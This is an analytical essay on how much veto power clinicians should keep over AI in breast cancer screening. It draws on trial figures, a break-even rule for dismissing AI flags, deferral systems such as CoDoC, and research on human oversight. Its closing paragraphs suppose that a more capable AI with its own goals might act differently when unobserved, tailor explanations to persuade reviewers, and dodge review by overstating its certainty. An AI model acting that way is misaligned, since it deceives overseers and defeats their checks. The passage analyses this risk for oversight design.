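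Only 29% of the high-risk women took part, and women who volunteer for a trial may have a higher risk than others. The trial took place at a single hospital, and two of the researchers co-founded a company that develops AI for breast imaging (Хусаинов, 2026, *Искусственный интеллект подсказал, кому после маммографии нужна МРТ груди*). Charities and public bodies were among the funders. The researchers built AISmartDensity themselves, and it is not yet approved for clinical use. Nobody knows whether the earlier diagnoses will reduce deaths from breast cancer.

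## What the cases imply for designing a human veto over a stronger AI

Automatic clearance and AI-selected MRI each remove the clinician's veto over one kind of AI result. Whether programs should narrow the veto further depends on how well clinicians use it, which override rates measure poorly. The table ranks the main programs by the number of cancers clinicians found per AI flag.

| Program | AI flags that clinicians reviewed | Flags per 1,000 women | Not recalled | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
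|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aberdeen | Double reading had ended without recall | 124 | 96% | 8 |
| Stockholm | Neither radiologist had flagged the woman | 34 | 95% | 10 |
| Hungary | Double reading had ended without recall | 88 | 97% | 11 |
| Gelsenkirchen | Neither radiologist had flagged the woman | 56 | 83% | 12 |
| Single American practice | The only radiologist had cleared the woman | 57 | About 94% | 18 |
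| Southern Sweden (MASAI) | All scans with a score of 10 | 72 | 86% | 72 |
| Germany (PRAIM) | One radiologist had called the scan normal | 9 | 76% | 91 |
| London | All AI flags | 78 | 67% | About 97 |

The London figures come from an experiment on old scans, so they count cancers that the pairs chose to recall.

Much of the variation in how often AI flags led to a diagnosis depends on whether readers had already picked out the obvious cancers. In Aberdeen, Stockholm, Hungary and Gelsenkirchen, two readers had already done so, and only about one in 100 of the remaining flags led to a diagnosis. The flags in MASAI and London included the obvious cancers.

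The threshold accounts for much of the rest. If Hungary had used the higher threshold that Ng and colleagues considered, and reviewers had made the same decision on each case, they would have dismissed 95% of flags instead of 97% and found 29 cancers per 1,000 flags instead of 11.

Even a perfect reviewer would dismiss nearly every flag in some of these programs. If 3% of Aberdeen's flags were on women with a cancer that further tests would find, a perfect reviewer would dismiss the other 97% of flags. A reviewer who dismissed 97% of flags at random would have the same override rate but miss almost all of those cancers.

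### When a veto does more good than harm

A veto spares healthy women an unnecessary recall but delays the diagnosis of some women with cancer. Suppose clinicians dismiss AI flags on H healthy women and C women with cancer, and missing one cancer does as much harm as V unnecessary recalls. The veto then prevents H unnecessary recalls and does as much harm as V × C of them, so it helps only if V is smaller than H/C.

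The same reasoning gives a rule for deciding whether to recall an individual woman. If her chance of having cancer is p, the expected harm is V × p from dismissing her flag and 1 − p from recalling her. Clinicians should therefore recall her if p is above 1/(1 + V).

In London, the pairs studied by Warren and colleagues overruled the AI on 2,307 women without cancer and 93 with it. They avoided about 25 false recalls for each cancer they dismissed, so the veto was worthwhile only if a program considers dismissing one cancer less harmful than 25 unnecessary recalls. If only the 48 cancers that the AI had marked in the right place are counted, the pairs avoided about 48 false recalls per dismissed cancer.

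No screening program appears to have published its own value for V. Researchers have estimated it from how readily radiologists recall women. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration, assumed in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* that experienced radiologists already make the best trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. Under that assumption, V equals the number of extra false alarms these radiologists would have to accept to find one more cancer. The paper used an earlier American estimate of 162 and calculated 111 for European double reading.

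A newer Dutch study points to a much lower value. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) asked 21 radiologists to rate how suspicious each scan looked during their normal work. The researchers used 40,829 readings to estimate the effect of a looser or stricter standard. For every 1,000 scans, the radiologists would have found 0.14 more cancers if they had called five more scans abnormal, and 0.27 fewer if they had called five fewer abnormal.

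| | False alarms per cancer |
|---|---|
| Dutch readers using a slightly stricter standard | 18 avoided per cancer lost |
| London pairs dismissing AI flags | 25 avoided per cancer dismissed |
| Dutch readers using a slightly looser standard | 35 added per cancer gained |
| London pairs in the arm without AI | 42 avoided per cancer dismissed |
| Fan and colleagues' value for Europe | 111 |
| American value | 162 |

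van der Waal and colleagues consider the current Dutch standard close to the best balance, which implies a V between about 18 and 35. London's 25 falls inside that range, so by Dutch standards the overrides were roughly neutral, and they were beneficial if only the 48 correctly marked cancers count. With a V of 111 or 162, they did more harm than good on either count.

The figure of 111 may be out of date, because Fan and colleagues derived it from an older Dutch study of film mammograms, at a recall rate of 3.2%. The new digital data still imply only about 30 to 35 near that rate, although they describe single readers and not the final decision after double reading.

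All these estimates also assume that existing practice is right. If American radiologists recall women partly because they fear lawsuits, the figure of 162 reflects that fear as well as patients' interests. A public program would do better to ask women how many false alarms they would accept.

For each cancer they dismissed, the London pairs avoided about 42 false recalls when no AI took part, compared with 25 when they dismissed the AI's flags. The AI flags they dismissed therefore contained a higher proportion of cancers than the human flags they dismissed. The pairs may have been too strict with the AI, but some of its correct flags were coincidences, and a fair comparison would require checking the location of the readers' flags in the same way.

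### Delay, overdiagnosis and the cost of recalls

Of the 93 cancers that the pairs dismissed, the clinics had found 13 at the original screen. The other 80 were found later, through symptoms or at the next screen. Most of the harm of dismissing a cancer is therefore a delay of up to three years. The Dutch program screens every two years, so a missed cancer is usually found sooner there than in England. That is a reason for England to use a higher V than the Netherlands.

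A recall helps only if it finds the cancer, so the chance used in the rule has to be the chance that a recall leads to a diagnosis. With a V of 111, the rule is to recall a woman if that chance is above 0.9%. About 0.8% of all the women in the London study had a cancer that the clinics did not find at the time. Counting all of those cancers would come close to justifying a recall for everyone, even though further tests would miss many of them.

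Overdiagnosis further weakens the case for recalling women. It hardly applies to the 28 interval cancers among the 93, because these were diagnosed between screens, usually after causing symptoms. It could apply to some of the 52 cancers found at the next screening round.

Suppose recalls would have led to a diagnosis for 36 of the 48 women whose cancers the AI marked correctly, and that four of those cancers would never have caused harm. The pairs would then have avoided about 72 false recalls for each useful diagnosis they delayed. These shares are guesses, but reasonable corrections like these can nearly triple the original figure of 25.

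Recalling all 2,400 women would also have raised London's recall rate from 3.9% to 9.2%. Because recalled women share the same clinics, longer queues could delay diagnosis for those with more obvious cancers. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* estimated from a model that AI alone could detect more cancers than AI with radiologist arbitration, but at a higher cost, and favored keeping the arbitration.

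A program could recall the few hundred flagged women with the highest chance of a detectable cancer, rather than all 2,400 or none. This would produce far fewer false alarms per diagnosis than the average of 25.

### Applying the same standard to scans the AI calls normal

Clinicians can also use their veto to recall a woman whom the AI rated normal. That power is worth keeping if they raise fewer than V false alarms for each cancer they find. They raised about 14 per cancer in Copenhagen, 34 in Stockholm, 42 in MASAI and 94 in the German study by Eisemann and colleagues. If V is 35, it is clearly worth keeping in Copenhagen and clearly not in Germany. If V is 111, it is worth keeping in all four cases.

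Simulations in which the AI clears some scans by itself give a similar range. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, list the cancers and recalls in each study they reviewed, which allows this comparison:

| Simulation on old scans | Recalls avoided | Cancers lost | False alarms avoided per cancer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: AI clears the lowest-scoring 19% | 190 | 1 | 189 |
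| Copenhagen: AI clears low scores and recalls the very highest | 541 | 12 | 44 |
| Malmö: AI clears about half of the scans | 117 | 6 | 19 |

The American and Malmö figures are uncertain because they rest on very few cancers. But the pattern makes sense, since a program that clears more scans has to clear more suspicious ones. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern when they analyzed the American data at different thresholds. Clearing 10% or 20% of scans barely changed the overall balance of benefit and harm, but clearing half clearly worsened it.

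### How the AI's place in the program affects the veto

Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies with just over a million examinations. Triage reduced recalls by 11% with no loss of detected cancers. Replacing one reader with an AI left detection about the same, but its effect on recalls ranged from a modest fall to a near doubling. It also created many more disagreements for clinicians to settle, and in two simulations arbitrations roughly quadrupled.

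Most of these studies used old scans, and many reused old arbitration decisions or left arbitration out, so they cannot show how clinicians would respond to an AI flag. That response decided the outcome in London. The review also makes at least one relevant error, listing a 21% fall in consensus cases when AI replaced a reader in Stockholm, although the trial's own counts show a 21% rise.

A simulation from Munich allowed no veto and recalled every woman whom either the AI or one radiologist flagged. This led to 4,551 recalls, versus 2,390 under the comparison arrangement, and both arrangements found 115 cancers.

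A program can also make the veto asymmetric by letting the AI add women to the recall list but never remove them, as in Aberdeen and Gelsenkirchen. In Gelsenkirchen, adding the AI to two radiologists produced about 14 false alarms for each extra cancer found. Lehnen and colleagues also estimated the results for the AI with only one radiologist. Based on those estimates, adding the second radiologist produced about 26 false alarms for each extra cancer found. Both additions are worthwhile if V is 35, and the radiologists caught some aggressive cancers that the AI missed.

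An AI that can only add recalls saves no reading time, so programs short of radiologists would need to combine it with some form of triage.

The right threshold also varies between programs. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled 14 studies of AI reading alone and measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.89, but the estimated plausible range for a new program was 0.73 to 0.96. A veto could be essential with an AI at the bottom of that range, even if it would be a burden with one at the top.

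### What clinicians know and when they know it

A clinician who judges a scan before seeing the AI's result can provide independent evidence. The Korean specialists did this, and they appear to have kept to their judgment on every cancer they had found and the AI had missed. But with this method clinicians must read every scan in full, so a program cannot also save time by having them skip some.

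People at a consensus meeting know that someone flagged the woman, but a program could hide whether it was the AI or a colleague. In the Strasbourg experiment, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected a mistaken AI more often when they knew it was an AI. Hiding the source would probably keep people from dismissing some correct flags, but also some false ones. It makes most sense where the AI's flags are at least as reliable as a colleague's.

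A veto is most useful when clinicians know something the AI does not, such as what a woman's last mammogram looked like. Letting the AI use earlier images should reduce that advantage, but it may not make the AI much more accurate. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which earlier images did not significantly improve an AI's accuracy. Using earlier images might still make the AI's marks more persuasive, because a reader could no longer assume that the AI had not compared the images.

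### Letting certainty decide who reads the scan

Dutch researchers tested a way to limit the human veto to scans on which the AI's score was uncertain. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes the study, led by Sarah Verboom at Radboud University Medical Center. The AI gave each scan a score for how likely it was to show cancer and a separate estimate of that score's uncertainty. If the uncertainty was low, the AI's decision to recall or clear the woman was final. Otherwise, two radiologists read the scan as usual.

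The researchers applied this rule to 41,469 old examinations from Utrecht, using half to set the thresholds and half to test them.

| Per 1,000 examinations | Double reading | Hybrid reading |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Examinations read by radiologists | 1,000 | 619 |

The AI was much more accurate when its predictions were certain (an AUC of 0.96) than when they were not (0.87). In the test half of the data, it wrongly cleared only one cancer that the original screening had found, a ductal carcinoma in situ. But that half had only about 140 such cancers, so the study could not rule out a small loss in detection.

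This method assumes that radiologists do better than the AI on the scans it finds hard, but they may not. Allegretto reports in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that Verboom said radiologists also made more mistakes on those scans. The AI was more often unsure about scans of younger women with dense breasts, so these women would benefit least from any advantage the AI has.

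The AI would have made 19% of the recall decisions on its own. Verboom suggested that women might find the method more acceptable if radiologists also checked those recalls. The medical news site AJMC quotes a similar proposal from the paper, in which the AI would decide alone only for scans with a low score and high certainty. Checking the recalls would take little time, since they are a small share of all scans, but radiologists could then once again dismiss a correct flag.

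*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system that decides whether to rely on the AI or a clinician for each case. It learns from past cases, using the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. For each range of scores, it estimates whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right, and assigns the case accordingly. This comparison is more useful than checking whether the AI is certain.

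Compared with double reading and arbitration on old British mammograms, CoDoC cut false alarms by 25% and clinicians' work by 66%, without missing more cancers. It could leave a case with the AI even when the AI was unsure, if clinicians had done worse on similar cases.

CoDoC and the Dutch method share the weak assumption that clinicians would read the remaining scans as they did in the past. Clinicians who know that a computer has sent them only the difficult cases may recall patients more readily. A new X-ray machine or software update could also make the learned rule wrong, and the screening program would need new cases with known diagnoses to correct it.

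### Straight recall and second reviews

Warren and colleagues mention sending women with very high AI scores straight to recall. MASAI came close to this by telling readers to recall the highest-scoring 1% unless the flag was obviously false, but readers did not recall 400 of those 655 women. Recalling all 400 would have been worthwhile if further tests had found enough cancers among them: at least 11 or 12 with a V of 35, or four with a V of 111.

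Both numbers are plausible, but nobody has reported how many of the 400 later had cancer. If well over 12 did, readers should lose the power to dismiss these flags, or at least need a second person to agree.

Requiring a second person adds little work when the AI flags few scans. It helps most when the first clinician is a generalist, as the American results from McCabe and colleagues suggest. It helps less when the second person looks at the same images and has the same reasons for doubt. In Aberdeen, four of the 11 extra cancers had already been through arbitration, so a new panel can reverse an earlier decision. But in London, two people judged every case together and still dismissed most of the early cancers. A different test, such as MRI, avoids relying on the same images but costs much more per woman.

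### Feedback and audits

Warren and colleagues suggest telling readers which of the AI's flags turned out to be cancer. Each reader would learn slowly this way, because in London each took part in dismissing only about eight cancers, and most of those were found only during the three years of follow-up. Programs could teach faster by collecting dismissed cancers from many sites and mixing them with dismissed false alarms, so that readers don't learn only to recall more women.

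Audits can directly measure how often clinicians wrongly dismiss AI flags. A program could pick dismissed flags at random and offer those women an MRI scan or an earlier mammogram. When pairs of clinicians in London dismissed AI flags, 2% of the women had a cancer that the AI had marked correctly. At that rate, testing 500 women could find up to ten cancers.

This kind of audit would give a program both numbers required to apply the break-even rule. It would also show whether clinicians are dismissing the right flags, which neither the override rate nor the PPV of recall can show.

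### What research on human oversight adds

Experiments in other fields suggest that people often make a stronger AI's decisions worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

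The Korean study fits this pattern closely. The specialists were arguably stronger than the AI, which raised many more false alarms than they did. They did better with its help than they or the AI did alone. The general radiologists were weaker than the AI, and with its help they did no better than the AI alone.

There are two good reasons to doubt that the average result applies to screening. First, most of the experiments gave one person the AI's advice on every case, while a screening program can decide in advance which cases need a person. Sossavi and colleagues found the most consistent benefits in programs that made this decision in advance. Second, clinicians often have information that the AI lacks, so an AI that is more accurate from the images alone may not be more accurate than a clinician who also considers symptoms and earlier mammograms.

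In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 policies and argues that most rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes without evidence that they can. Such a policy can make a faulty system look safe and shift the blame for its errors to the staff who use it. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to show that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works.

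Screening partly supports this. The London pairs were good at removing false alarms, but when they reviewed the AI's flags, they were no better than chance at identifying the cancers the clinics had missed. Both results would count as successful oversight under a rule that only required a human decision. Under Green's proposal, a screening program would have to state which mistakes it expects clinicians to catch, then test whether they catch them.

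Human oversight has purposes besides accuracy. A woman may want a person to explain the decision and take responsibility for it, and RSNA reports that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. That is a good reason to keep a radiologist involved, but the radiologist does not need the power to dismiss every AI flag to serve these purposes. For example, a radiologist could explain a recall that the program's rules made automatic.

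Another reply is that programs can't prove how well oversight works until they use it. This is a fair objection to demanding complete evidence in advance, but it doesn't excuse a program that has used AI for several years and never followed up the flags its clinicians dismissed.

### How far these lessons apply to more capable AI

Screening has the narrow task of deciding whether to recall each woman. The two main errors are recalling a woman who doesn't have cancer and missing a cancer, so a single exchange rate between them can summarize the trade-off. An AI that writes software, plans a military operation or runs a laboratory can make many kinds of mistakes. Nobody could list them all in advance, let alone agree how many needless refusals would be as bad as one harmful approval.

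Screening programs also eventually find out whether most of their decisions were right. Finding the cancers that London's clinics had missed took three years, but researchers could then check thousands of decisions. If an AI gives advice that no expert can evaluate and no later event confirms, a program can't tell whether an override was right, train people with feedback, or learn a rule like CoDoC's.

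Screening cases are numerous and similar, so a program can make a mistake about one woman and still learn how to treat the next. The break-even rule works with averages, which suits a decision that clinicians make thousands of times a year. It is much less useful for a decision that an organization makes once, or one whose worst outcome is irreversible for everyone, where a veto could be wrong 99 times in 100 and still be worth having.

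Even in screening, the AI's average performance doesn't show the full value of a veto. When Google's AI first ran on new mammograms at two London screening services, sending every woman it flagged straight to recall would have meant calling back about one woman in eight until the researchers raised the threshold. Arbitrators would have dismissed most of those flags. A program that narrows the veto because the AI usually performs well therefore needs another way to stop the AI quickly when it performs badly.

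Finally, a mammography AI has no stake in whether clinicians accept its flags. It does not choose which cancers to miss, hold back evidence or change its behavior during testing. Its past mistakes are therefore a fair guide to its future mistakes on similar scans, which justifies giving it the final say where its record is better than the clinicians'.

A more capable AI with goals of its own might behave well on the cases people check and differently on the rest. It might also learn which explanations persuade reviewers. Its good record would then be weaker evidence that people can safely give up their veto. Using the AI's stated certainty to decide which cases people review would be especially risky, because the AI could avoid review by claiming to be sure.
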